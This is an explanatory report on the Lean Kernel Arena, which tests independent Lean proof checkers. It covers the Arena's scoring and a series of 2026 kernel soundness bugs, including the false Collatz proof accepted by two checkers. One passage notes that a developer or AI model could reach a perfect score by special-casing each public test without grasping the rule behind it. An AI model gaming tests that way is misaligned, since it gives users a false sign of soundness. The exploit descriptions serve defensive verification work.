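Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena on 19 January 2026 to collect such files and run every available checker on them. The first result came little more than an hour later, when Hanson noticed in the forum thread Lean Kernel Arena that nanoda had failed one test by accepting a "theorem" whose type was not a proposition. He asked whether this mattered, since a theorem and a definition go through nearly the same checks. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove `False` this way. But the official kernel and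 Lean4Lean both enforced the rule, and he had little besides the official kernel to use as a specification. Bailey added the check to nanoda less than an hour after Hanson's question.

### The test files

Each test is one export file. Some are invalid and a checker should reject them, and some are valid and it should accept them. Others have no agreed answer. On 28 November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena had 277 files:

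| Kind of file | Invalid | Valid | No set answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole libraries and projects, such as Mathlib | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Tutorial | 47 | 94 | 0 |
| Small files, mostly aimed at particular mistakes | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Performance | 8 | 38 | 0 |
| Corner cases | 0 | 1 | 30 |

The tutorial files are for people writing a new checker. They start with a single definition and go on to inductive types, recursors and quotients, so a developer can work through them in order and add one feature at a time. Many of the invalid files break a single rule. For example, one declares two definitions with the same name, and another has a theorem that uses itself as its proof. The file with the theorem that isn't a proposition is now number 12.

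In February, Breitner pointed out that nobody had written down what an external checker must do, which led to the corner cases. If the official kernel is the specification, a checker must also copy the kernel's failures to recognize true equalities, and a developer who improves on the kernel gets a worse score. Breitner considered labelling files that expose these failures as tests of an "alternative world". Under the current rules, a file has no set answer and doesn't count toward the score if the difference in behavior it tests isn't known to affect soundness and rarely comes up in practice.

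### How the ranking works

A checker can also decline a file, for instance because it doesn't support some feature of Lean. It does so with exit code 2, whereas exit code 1 means it rejected the proof, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*, the page of a control program that declines everything. Crashes and timeouts also count as declining, and a declined file counts as neither a right nor a wrong answer.

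The Arena sorts the checkers by these criteria, using each one only to break ties in those before it:

1. the number of invalid files accepted
2. the number of valid files rejected
3. the time for Mathlib, with checkers that don't manage it below those that do
4. the number of files declined

The table of 28 November had 36 entries. These seven show how the criteria work out:

| Rank | Checker | Language | Invalid accepted | Valid rejected | Declined | Mathlib |
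|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63.0 s |
| 12 | nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| 17 | official kernel, v4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| 25 | overfull | TeX | 0 | 0 | 67 | timed out |
| 26 | Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| 33 | rpylean | Python | 4 | 0 | 2 | 96.3 s |
| 36 | nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 | 2 | crashed |

The "declined" column leaves out the corner cases. The official kernel timed out on two of those, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* records.

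rpylean checks Mathlib 21 times as fast as the official kernel and still comes 33rd, because it accepts four invalid files. That seems right for a tool whose purpose is to reject false proofs. The treatment of declined files is harder to defend. overfull is written in TeX, a typesetting language, and can't finish Mathlib, yet it ranks just above Lean4Lean, which can. Lean4Lean rejects seven valid files, and overfull avoids wrong answers by declining 67. By the same rules, a program that declined everything would also beat Lean4Lean.

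The rule encourages developers of unfinished checkers to be honest about what they don't support, and without it most of these checkers would be at the bottom of the table for missing features. But it also makes the rank a poor guide for choosing a second checker, and the separate columns are more useful for that.

Of the 36 entries, 27 accept no invalid files. The other nine include vow-lean-kernel, which accepts two, although its description on the Lean Kernel Arena calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

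Some of the 36 entries are variants of the same kernel. The official kernel appears twice, as a release and as a nightly build, and kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of the same code compiled for different targets. Judging by their names, several other entries are also variants of one another.

### What the times measure

The times in the table are virtual CPU time. The Arena counts the instructions the processor executes and divides by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes for Mathlib correspond to about 12 trillion instructions, and nano-lean's 63 seconds to about 380 billion. Stopwatch times would depend on the machine and whatever else was running on it.

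The instruction count can be a poor guide to how long a user waits. It covers the total work, so it doesn't show the time a checker saves by splitting that work among several threads, as nanoda does. It also treats every instruction as equally fast, which makes a program that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory look faster than it is. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*, results are only really comparable within a round, because the checkers, the tests and the version of Lean all change between rounds.

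When Hanson asked why nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel, Bailey answered that nanoda has only one job, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management. He thought its way of numbering free variables might also help with caching, but was less sure of that.

The performance tests show how much one missing shortcut can slow a checker down. Most are small files that take a long time to check if the checker does things in the wrong order or repeats work. On `proj-applied-struct`, the official kernel takes 14.0 seconds and nano-lean about a thousandth of a second. On `let-fold`, nanoda takes 31 times as long as the official kernel, although nanoda is faster on Mathlib. A proof that contains such a pattern may be quick in one checker and impractically slow in another.

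Rejecting can also take much longer than accepting. The official kernel accepts the valid file `loop-unfolded-once` in half a second but takes 14.2 seconds to reject its invalid counterpart. A checker can stop once it finds one way to show that two terms are equal, but it has to try the other ways before it gives up.

### A comparison that could not fail

Nanoda once accepted a proof of `False` in a file of only 128 lines, which is now the test `nat-rec-rules`. The file declares the natural numbers and supplies a recursor for them, but with a false computation rule for successors:

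```
correct:  Nat.rec z s (succ n)  ⇝  s n (Nat.rec z s n)
forged:   Nat.rec z s (succ n)  ⇝  z
```

The forged rule ignores the step function and always returns the result for zero. A checker is supposed to compare the file's rules with its own. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, nanoda mistakenly compared the file's rules, in effect, with themselves, so they always matched.

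The forged rule can be used to prove `False` through addition. Suppose addition is defined by recursion on the second number, with n + 0 = n as the base case. The forged rule then makes n + succ m reduce to n for every m, so the checker would accept 2 + succ m = 2 as a general theorem. Setting m = 1 gives 2 + 2 = 2. But when both numbers are literals, the checker uses its built-in arithmetic instead of the recursor and gets 4. Therefore 4 = 2, and `False` follows.

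The contradiction needs both halves, the forged rule for variables and the correct arithmetic for literals.

Ordinary use would not have exposed this bug. When lean4export exports a real library, the rules in the export are correct, so a comparison that can't fail gives the same answer as a working one. Someone reading the code could also miss the bug, because the code does have a comparison where one is needed.

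Bailey had warned in 2021 about forged recursors in export files, yet years later he wrote a version of nanoda that accepted them, which shows how easy this kind of mistake is to miss, even for someone who knows about it.

### A flag that should not be trusted

The test `nat-rec-k-lie` targets a different part of the same recursor, the one for the natural numbers. The file falsely sets the recursor's K flag, a single yes-or-no field, so the computation rules can stay unchanged.

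The K flag lets a checker substitute a constructor for a value that it hasn't reduced to a constructor. This is harmless for a proof of an equality, because all proofs of the same proposition are equal. But a natural number may be zero or a successor, and these are not equal, so a checker that accepts the flag for natural numbers replaces any number with zero.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"* describes how this leads to a contradiction. Take a property g, defined by recursion, that is true of zero and false of every successor. A checker that trusts the flag has two ways to compute it, and they disagree:

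```
g n  ⇝  True     the flag lets the checker replace n with zero
g 1  ⇝  False    the literal 1 bypasses the flag and counts as a successor
```

By the first line, g n holds for every n, so it holds for 1. By the second line, g 1 is `False`.

Unlike `nat-rec-rules`, this test isn't known to have exposed a bug in any real checker. All 36 entries in the November table reject it. In an earlier list of results, the only program that accepted it was parse-only, a control that doesn't check the proofs. The test covers a mistake that a developer could easily make, since reading a flag from the exported file takes less work than deriving it.

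Both tests suggest that a checker should compute everything it can from the constructors and at most compare the file's version with the result. This rule is necessary because the export format contains redundant fields. These fields save a developer some work at first, because a checker can run on valid files before it can generate a recursor. But until the developer writes that part, the checker accepts the file's recursors without checking them.

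Newer checkers still have trouble with recursors and nested types. The nine entries that accept invalid files do so 29 times, and in 21 of those cases the test's name refers to recursors or nested types. Six of the nine accept the same file, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Generating recursors for nested types is probably the hardest part of a Lean kernel to write, and these results suggest that it is also the part of a second checker that most needs testing.

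### Right answers for the wrong reason

The Arena records whether a checker rejected an invalid file, but not why. A program that rejected every file would get all 97 invalid files right, which is one reason the valid files matter even for judging soundness.

Some tests come in pairs, a valid file and an almost identical invalid one, and these show that the problem is not only theoretical. The Lean Kernel Arena gives these times for Lean4Lean on `proj-applied-struct` and its two invalid variants:

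| File | Correct answer | Lean4Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `proj-applied-struct` | accept | rejects | 782 ms |
| `proj-applied-struct-bad` | reject | rejects | 781 ms |
| `proj-applied-struct-arg-bad` | reject | rejects | 782 ms |

Lean4Lean almost certainly stops at the same point in all three, before it reaches the part that differs. It may be hitting its limit on nested calls. Either way, it is credited with two correct rejections without detecting either error. It also didn't detect the error in two more of its 97 correct rejections, where it rejects the valid twin as well.

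Nanoda's score has a similar weakness. The Arena reports all of nanoda's failures as rejections, so a crash on an invalid file would count as a correct rejection. This is less worrying because nanoda rejects none of the valid files, but most invalid files have no closely matching valid file to compare with.

If a checker rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reason, the user is still protected from accepting a false theorem. But if Carneiro raises the limit or removes whatever else is stopping Lean4Lean, it will reach those four errors for the first time, and the earlier scores don't show that it will catch them.

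### What a perfect score leaves open

Eleven of the 36 entries, including the official kernel, accept every valid file and reject every invalid one. Nanoda falls short only because it declines to judge two valid files with unusual numbering. These results suggest, but do not prove, that these checkers are sound.

The official kernel has shown that a checker can pass every test in the Lean Kernel Arena and still be unsound. In February 2026, Breitner reported that the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean could each pass every test in the Arena, though not all with the same versions of the files. Lean 4.28.0 came out that month, and its kernel had a then-unknown soundness bug that could make it accept a proof of `False`. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the bug was still there in version 4.33.0. The developers have since fixed it, the Arena now has a test for it, and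 the official kernel again gets every answer right.

Each test in the suite covers a mistake that someone has already made or thought of. The suite is therefore very good at keeping old bugs from coming back and at catching mistakes that new developers tend to repeat, but it gives much weaker evidence about new kinds of mistakes. Acceptance by two checkers does not guarantee that a proof is valid either. The release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) describe one proof that exploited unrelated bugs in the official kernel and in nanoda.

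Developers can also fit their checkers to the tests. Anyone can download all 97 invalid files, and many come with an explanation of the trick. This is deliberate, and the tutorial is meant to be used this way. But a developer or an AI model that keeps running the suite and fixing whatever fails will eventually get a perfect score. Two checkers can then have identical scores even if one developer understood the rule behind each test and the other added a special case for each file. The number of perfect scores would mean more if the Arena kept some invalid files secret until the end of a round.

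For the same reason, a new invalid file is most useful when it is first added, before anyone has had a chance to respond to it. Users learned something important about nanoda when it failed `nat-rec-rules`. Now that every complete checker passes, the file mostly helps catch regressions.

Breitner has encouraged people to look for new holes. He wrote a deliberately simple kernel, mini, that covers only part of Lean, and in February he offered a drink to anyone who could make it accept something false, which he expected to be possible. Some of his choices in writing it were risky, and he pointed out that others might be able to exploit them even though he had failed to. Each hole would also reveal a test missing from the tutorial. In November mini accepted none of the invalid files, although it declined 21 of them.

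The Arena also doesn't test anything that happens before a checker opens the file, so a checker with a perfect score can still be given a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The day after the Arena opened, Jason Rute proposed a second version for tools like comparator and SafeVerify, with tests that tamper with the environment, remove the theorem or try to change files on disk. Breitner preferred to test only whether a given text file contains a good proof or a bad one. He called the Arena "a nice safe walled garden" and said it was only one part of the solution.

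## Bugs in Lean's official kernel that a second checker can catch

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for at least eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it.

The kind of second check needed to catch a false proof depends on the bug. Some bugs can be triggered only by a metaprogram that runs in the kernel's process and passes the kernel an object that no text file can express. Exporting the proof removes that object, so even the same kernel will reject the proof in a fresh process. Other bugs are triggered by terms that the export file reproduces faithfully. The official kernel will accept such a proof again, so only a checker that works differently can catch the error.

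### A free variable that a text file cannot hold

Patrick Hulin found a bug of the first kind with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The bug concerned opaque declarations, whose values the kernel checks once and then never unfolds. The value of any declaration must contain no free variables, but the official kernel enforced this only for definitions and theorems.

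A free variable can act as a hidden assumption. To check a proof of "if p, then q", the kernel introduces a temporary variable that stands for a proof of p. The proof of q can use this variable because the surrounding binder makes p a condition of the theorem. If a finished value still contained such a variable, no binder would make p a condition, so the value could rely on p without anyone having proved it.

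Lean's elaborator doesn't produce such values, so someone has to write a metaprogram that builds one and passes it to the kernel. The developers didn't consider this a new attack, because a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's process already had more direct methods, such as Limperg's trick, which skips the kernel altogether.

Exporting the proof prevents the attack. The export format identifies variables only by counting binders and has no entry for a temporary variable with its own identifier, so lean4export cannot write the value. The closest a file can come is an index that counts past the outermost binder. The Lean Kernel Arena tests for this with `loose-bvar-value`, which none of the 36 programs in its November table accepts.

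Replaying the proof with leanchecker would probably not have caught the bug, because an .olean file can store the variable and an unpatched kernel would skip the same check again. The malformed number that Hanson used in January 2026 got past lean4checker in the same way.

### The fixes in Lean 4.33.0

More fixes followed within three weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, of which these six fix a known or possible soundness bug. The numbers identify pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to Lean's code.

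| PR | What went wrong | Soundness bug | Affects users of comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14498 | The kernel allowed free variables in opaque values | yes | no |
| 14607 | Other checks against free variables were missing | possibly | no |
| 14609 | The module system had a soundness flaw | yes | no |
| 14616 | Names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | yes | no |
| 14577 | The kernel did not type-check some arguments of nested types | yes | yes |
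| 14613 | The kernel did not recognize some levels as possibly `Prop` | yes | yes |

The other six changes make the kernel stricter or more robust without closing a known hole. For instance, one affects only declarations marked `partial` or `unsafe`.

Comparator sends the exported proof through the official kernel again, so the last column comes close to showing which bugs survive export. PR 14616 may be an exception. When the kernel translates a nested type into a mutual one, it gives the temporary types names that contain `_nested`, and it now rejects such names in a user's declarations. An export file can still contain these names, because it can hold any text. The Arena has an export file called `nested-name-capture`, apparently about this kind of clash, which three of the 36 programs accept. If the release notes are right that comparator's users were safe, something other than the text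 format must have protected them.

For the two bugs that affected comparator, the notes recommend also running an external checker such as nanoda. PR 14577 fixed the bug in nested types that Ramana Kumar found in July.

### A proposition the kernel failed to recognize

PR 14613 concerns a rule about projections, which access a field of a structure. Lean does not allow a projection to take a data field out of a proof, because all proofs of a proposition count as equal. Before allowing a projection, the kernel must therefore check whether the structure is a proposition, meaning its type is `Sort 0`.

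But there is more than one way to write 0. The level imax(1, 0) is 0, because imax is 0 whenever its second part is, so `Sort (imax 1 0)` is the same as `Prop`. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"*, the old kernel knew this when it compared two types but not when it decided about a projection, where it looked for a literal 0:

```
Is Sort (imax 1 0) the same as Prop?         yes, the levels are equal
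Does the ban on taking out data apply?       no, the level isn't written as 0
```

The test file declares a structure at this level with one Boolean field. The first answer makes any two values of the structure proofs of the same proposition, and therefore equal. The second lets the kernel extract their fields, so `true` equals `false`.

The missing step was to simplify the level before testing it. Levels with parameters need extra care because a type at level imax(1, u) can be a proposition or hold data, depending on u.

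Export preserves this exploit. The file's table of levels contains imax(1, 0) exactly as the author wrote it, and an unpatched kernel mishandles it again. The kernel of Lean 4.28.0 accepts the file, while the versions of nanoda, Lean4Lean, kiota and rpylean in the Arena reject it. These results show how the checkers behave now that the test exists, so they don't prove that all four would have caught the bug in July.

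### The universe bug of 2022

An earlier bug also involved universe levels. In October 2022, Shastri reported in *Bug in kernel level normalization* that the kernel had rejected a valid definition. To compare two levels, the kernel first converted each to a standard form. For a level such as imax(u, v) + 1, it separated the 1 from imax(u, v), simplified imax(u, v), and did not add the 1 back.

A wrong rejection is harmless, but the same mistake could make two different levels look equal. Eight days after the report, Shastri found a way to send declarations straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's elaborator. The elaborator had its own version of the function, which added the number back correctly and would have rejected a bad definition before it reached the kernel.

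Carneiro first thought that sending declarations to the kernel should be safe, but less than 40 minutes later he posted a proof of `False` for which `#print axioms` listed no axioms. He had used the bug to define a type of types that belongs to itself, which leads to a contradiction known as Girard's paradox. He already had a proof of the paradox from Lean 3 and only had to translate it.

This exploit needed a metaprogram, as Hulin's did, but unlike Hulin's it left behind an ordinary term with ordinary levels, which an export file can carry. Whether an attack survives export therefore depends on the object it leaves in the environment rather than on whether it needs a metaprogram.

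Carneiro wanted to try the proof on an external checker and asked whether trepplein could read Lean 4 proofs. Rish Vaishnav replied with results from Yatima, an unfinished checker that evaluates terms by a different method. Yatima rejected the definition of the self-containing type because its level was one too high. Lean 3 also rejected the equivalent definition.

The Lean Kernel Arena now has a test for this mistake. *Test "level-imax-normalization"* uses the levels imax(0, v) and imax(0, v) + 1, which are 0 and 1 when v is 0. A checker that drops the 1 will accept the type of `true` and `false` as a proposition. All 36 programs in the November table reject the file.

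### Two answers to the same question

The bugs described so far each came from one missing step, but the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* combines a flaw in how the kernel stored equalities with a flaw in how it checked projections. The official kernel still accepted this file in version 4.33.0, after the August fixes.

The file contains three functions, here called A, B and C. The kernel uses proof irrelevance to show that A equals B and that B equals C. It can't confirm directly that A equals C, because the proofs inside them have different types. This failure of transitivity also makes checkers reject some valid proofs.

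The kernel stored its successful comparisons in a union-find structure, which merges equal terms into groups. Once it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, all three were in one group, and it could conclude that A equals C by looking up the group. This conclusion is valid because equality is transitive in Lean's formal rules, but the kernel reached it inconsistently. Before looking up the group, it compared the two terms' hash codes, which are short numbers computed from their contents, and skipped the lookup if the codes differed.

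Whoever wrote the file picked constants that make two hash codes coincide in one situation and differ in another. The file then declares a type, `Owner`, that is a proposition only if A equals C:

| | With a temporary variable | With a specific value |
|---|---|---|
| Hash codes | coincide | differ |
| Does A equal C? | yes, from the cache | no |
| Type of `Owner` | reduces to `Prop` | does not reduce any further |

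When the kernel first checks `Owner`, the expression contains a temporary variable, so the kernel accepts it as a proposition. Later the file applies `Owner` to a specific value and takes a projection. The kernel must check again whether `Owner` is a proposition, but this time the type of `Owner` does not reduce to `Prop` or any other sort.

The second flaw is in the kernel's test for propositions. The test looked for a literal `Sort 0` and didn't find one, so the kernel treated `Owner` as a non-proposition and let the file extract a field that holds `true` or `false`. It should have stopped with an error, since it couldn't determine what kind of type it had.

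From there, the proof that `true` equals `false` works as in the previous test.

Some other kernels reject `Owner` because its result type doesn't reduce to a sort, while others accept the type but reject the projection. In the November table, 33 of the 36 programs reject the file, two decline it and one runs out of time. The exploit depends on such specific details of the official kernel's cache and hash codes that almost any difference in those parts should break it, and even Lean4Lean, a port of that kernel, rejects the file.

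### Each flaw was enough alone

Either flaw alone also leads to a proof of `False`. The Arena's test `rec-missing-ih` uses only the cache. In this test, the hash codes match while the kernel works out a recursor's type but not its computation rules. The type then requires four arguments in one case, including an induction hypothesis, but the rule supplies only three. The next argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis.

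Comparing the recursor in the file with a newly generated one doesn't help because, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, an affected kernel generates the same broken recursor. Two other checkers, rpylean and nyaya, also accepted this file in the Arena's first published results for it, but rpylean now rejects it.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* uses only the projection flaw. The test replaces a proof of one proposition with a proof of another that the kernel considers equal, which is enough to make the type stuck. Each comparison always gives the same result, so a better cache would not have prevented this.

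A second check with nanoda would not have caught this flaw. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), nanoda also accepted a false proof based on it, while the developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the flaw. The current nanoda rejects the Arena's file, but still-nanoda, a variant of nanoda judging by its name, accepts it. July's nested-type bug was in both the official kernel and Lean4Lean, but not in nanoda. Running both checkers would have given better protection than picking the more independent one.

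Lean 4.33.1 fixed both flaws. The new cache stores only the exact pairs that the kernel has compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect later ones. The test for propositions now stops with an error if a type doesn't reduce to a sort. The developers had to make this change twice, because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the old test, next to a comment that it should use the shared one.

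They also made the kernel check the recursors it generates. The kernel now confirms that the result of each computation rule has the type specified by the recursor. Confirming only that the rule has some type isn't enough, because a function that has not received all its arguments is also well typed.

Because of these fixes, a newer official kernel is a useful second checker for older proofs. The Arena's official kernel is version 4.35.0, and it reads test files that came from Lean 4.26 and 4.29. A project that can't easily upgrade Lean can therefore still export its theorems and check them with a repaired kernel. This protects only against bugs that have already been fixed.

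### Memory and arithmetic

A kernel can apply every rule of type theory correctly and still accept a false proof because of a bug in the runtime it runs on. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter is a signed 32-bit integer, so a file that creates enough references can make it overflow, and the runtime then frees memory that the kernel is still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could lead to a proof of `False`. That figure is plausible because the counter overflows at about two billion references, which take up about 17 GB at eight bytes each.

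Since version 4.33.1, the runtime no longer frees an object whose counter has overflowed. Nanoda was never affected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. Lean4Lean does use it, so it offers little protection against this bug.

An earlier memory error was in the official kernel's own C++ code. One function assumed it could always replace a name with its definition. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "constlevels"*, the replacement failed if the file gave the definition the wrong number of universe levels, and the kernel then corrupted its memory. The faulty reference is an ordinary entry in an export file, so running the kernel in a fresh process would not have prevented the error.

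The kernel's built-in arithmetic is a third source of errors. In early 2021, while Lean 4 was still in development, the built-in function for remainders returned 0 for 1 mod 0. Lean defines n mod 0 as n, so the correct answer was 1. A user could prove 1 mod 0 = 1 from the definition and 1 mod 0 = 0 by computation, then combine the two to prove 1 = 0.

Lean's kernel uses GMP, a C library, for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. The developers now require 6.3.0 and point out that kernels without GMP would catch such errors. Nanoda is one such kernel and uses an arithmetic library written entirely in Rust. If a false proof depends on a GMP error, nanoda computes a different number and the comparison in the proof fails.

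The kernel now also limits each number it computes to 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit. That still allows more than 300 million decimal digits. The limit stops a short proof from tying up the machine with an enormous calculation, and it keeps GMP within the range where people have used it most.

### Who found the bugs

Until the summer of 2026, people found these bugs by noticing something odd or by looking for tricks. Shastri started from an error message that made no sense, and Hanson started from simpler examples of the same kind of trick. Carneiro found the overflow in Lean's expression data when a proof about Lean4Lean failed, so it is the only bug here found through formal verification. Kumar is credited with finding the nested-type bug of July, and Lean's release notes don't mention an AI system in connection with it.

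AI has since found several of the most intricate bugs. Daniel Selsam, who wrote the tc checker for Lean 3 and now works at OpenAI, reported the cache flaw, the projection flaw and the counter overflow with the help of OpenAI's internal models. An OpenAI agent then turned the cache flaw into two exploits. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes this work as adversarial testing and notes that all three bugs need a deliberately constructed input. They endanger people who check proofs from strangers, but not projects that compile only their own code.

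A program can easily find constants that make the right hash codes coincide, a tedious task for a person, so it is less safe to assume that nobody would bother to exploit an obscure flaw. Both of the agent's exploits depended on the official kernel's cache, and nanoda caught both.

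## When two checkers accept the same false proof

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

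Kumar had produced the proof with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a version of nanoda that was about a week old accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it relied on a kernel bug that made it possible to prove any statement.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, according to de Moura's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. Lean 4.32.2 came out with the fix the same day.

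### The argument that the kernel dropped

The bug was in the official kernel's treatment of nested types. The kernel replaces the outer type with a temporary copy, runs its checks on the copy, and then puts the original back. In this example, the outer type has a parameter that it never uses:

```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Labelled α n

inductive T where
  | leaf : T
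  | node : Labelled T 5 → T
```

A value of type `Labelled α n` contains something of type α and nothing else. The number n appears in the type, but no constructor stores anything that depends on it. Lean's developers call this a phantom parameter. To check `T`, the kernel makes a copy of `Labelled` that is specialized to `T`:

```
mutual
  inductive T where
    | leaf : T
    | node : LabelledT → T
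  inductive LabelledT where
    | mk : T → LabelledT
end
```

The copy omits the 5 because nothing in it needs that argument. This is harmless for a number, but the old kernel would have treated `Labelled T True` the same way, even though `Labelled` requires a number there and `True` is a proposition. The copy would have passed every check, and the kernel would then have put `Labelled T True` back and stored it in the environment. Many rules in the rest of the kernel are valid only if stored expressions are well typed, and an ill-typed argument in this position was enough to get a proof of `False` accepted.

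People who knew this code had worried about it. In October 2024, Breitner (2024) wrote in *kernel extension*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the handling of mutual types would be high on his list. Arthur Adjedj, who was extending the translation of nested types, agreed, but had earlier argued that the translation itself added little risk because the kernel runs all the important checks on its output. A phantom argument doesn't reach the output, so those checks miss it.

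Lean's elaborator checks these arguments, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. Triggering it required a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the kernel. But exporting the proof did not remove the exploit, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that it also worked through comparator.

Lean4Lean had the same bug. In Breitner's thread, Carneiro had described Lean4Lean as a "carbon copy" of the C++ code and asked to be told of any kernel changes so that he could keep it that way.

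### Why nanoda accepted the proof too

Nanoda did type-check phantom arguments, but it made a mistake with projections. An export file records a projection as the name of a structure type, the number of a field and the value that contains the field. For a pair `p`, the entry for `p.1` means "the first field of a `Prod`, taken from `p`". A checker has to confirm that `p` is a `Prod`, but the older nanoda did not verify the structure name.

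Kumar's proof used both gaps with a single expression. The expression sat in a phantom position, where the official kernel never checked it. Nanoda did check the expression but could not detect the kind of mistake in it.

| Checker | Checks phantom arguments | Checks the type name in a projection | Verdict on the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | no | never reaches the projection | accepts |
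| nanoda, about a week old | yes | no | accepts |
| nanoda, up to date | yes | yes | rejects |

Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's bug. The fix came about a week before Gopinathan's report and several days before Kumar published the proof, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof from the day it was published.

The timing looks suspicious. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available, which would explain why two bugs came to light within days of each other. The bugs that OpenAI's models found in the following weeks fit this explanation, though the model could also have seen the report. If it did use the report, any published bug in one checker can be reused as part of an attack on people who haven't updated that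 checker.

### Does an attacker need the same bug twice?

In a March 2026 essay, de Moura argued that an attacker would need the same bug in every kernel. In November, the Hindustan Times gave a similar reason for trusting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, writing that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Kumar's proof is a counterexample to de Moura's claim because the two bugs were unrelated.

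Combining two bugs is usually harder than finding them. Suppose only the official kernel accepts one false proof, and only nanoda accepts another. Putting both proofs in one file does not work, because each checker rejects the proof that exploits the other's bug. The attacker needs a single false step that both checkers accept, each because of its own bug.

The phantom-parameter bug made it easy to get one false proof past two checkers. The kernel ignored the argument, so the argument could be any expression that another checker wrongly accepted. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 attribute the combination to the nature of the bug. The cache flaw that Lean's developers fixed in August was much less flexible, because it worked only with particular terms whose hash codes coincided at the right moment. An attacker would have had to make those same terms trigger an error in nanoda. De Moura's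 claim is closer to the truth for bugs like the cache flaw, but it fails when a kernel skips a check altogether.

The newspaper's version of the claim also has a counterexample, because both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof based on August's faulty test for propositions. Nanoda is not a port of the official kernel, so two people's code seems to have gone wrong at the same point. Users who relied on both checkers were therefore exposed twice in one summer, once through two different mistakes and once through what appears to be the same mistake in both.

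De Moura concludes in his postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. A statement such as "two kernels accepted this proof" is therefore incomplete without the version numbers.

Nested types and built-in projections are on Carneiro's list of Lean 4's additions to the kernel. The official kernel was not entirely strict about projections either. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records that the kernel now checks the type name when comparing two projections, a change the developers classify as hardening. If some parts of a kernel are harder to get right than others, different authors will tend to make mistakes in the same parts.

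### Failures that coincide

Two checkers are more likely to fail together when the same files are hard for both. Suppose each checker gives a wrong answer on 1 percent of files. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 percent of files. Now suppose that a tenth of the files are hard, and that each checker fails independently on a tenth of the hard files and on none of the others. Each checker still fails on 1 percent of all files, but both fail on 1 percent of the hard files. That is 0.1 percent of all files, ten times the rate in the first case.

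| Number of checkers | All wrong, if failures are independent | All wrong, if failures fall in the same hard tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Each extra checker reduces the joint failures by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The failures in the second column can occur even if no developer copied another's work. The checkers still fail independently among the hard files, and their failures are correlated overall only because the same files are hard for all of them.

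Engineers have proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently. The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, for which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

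Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

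Some of the shared mistakes are understandable. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

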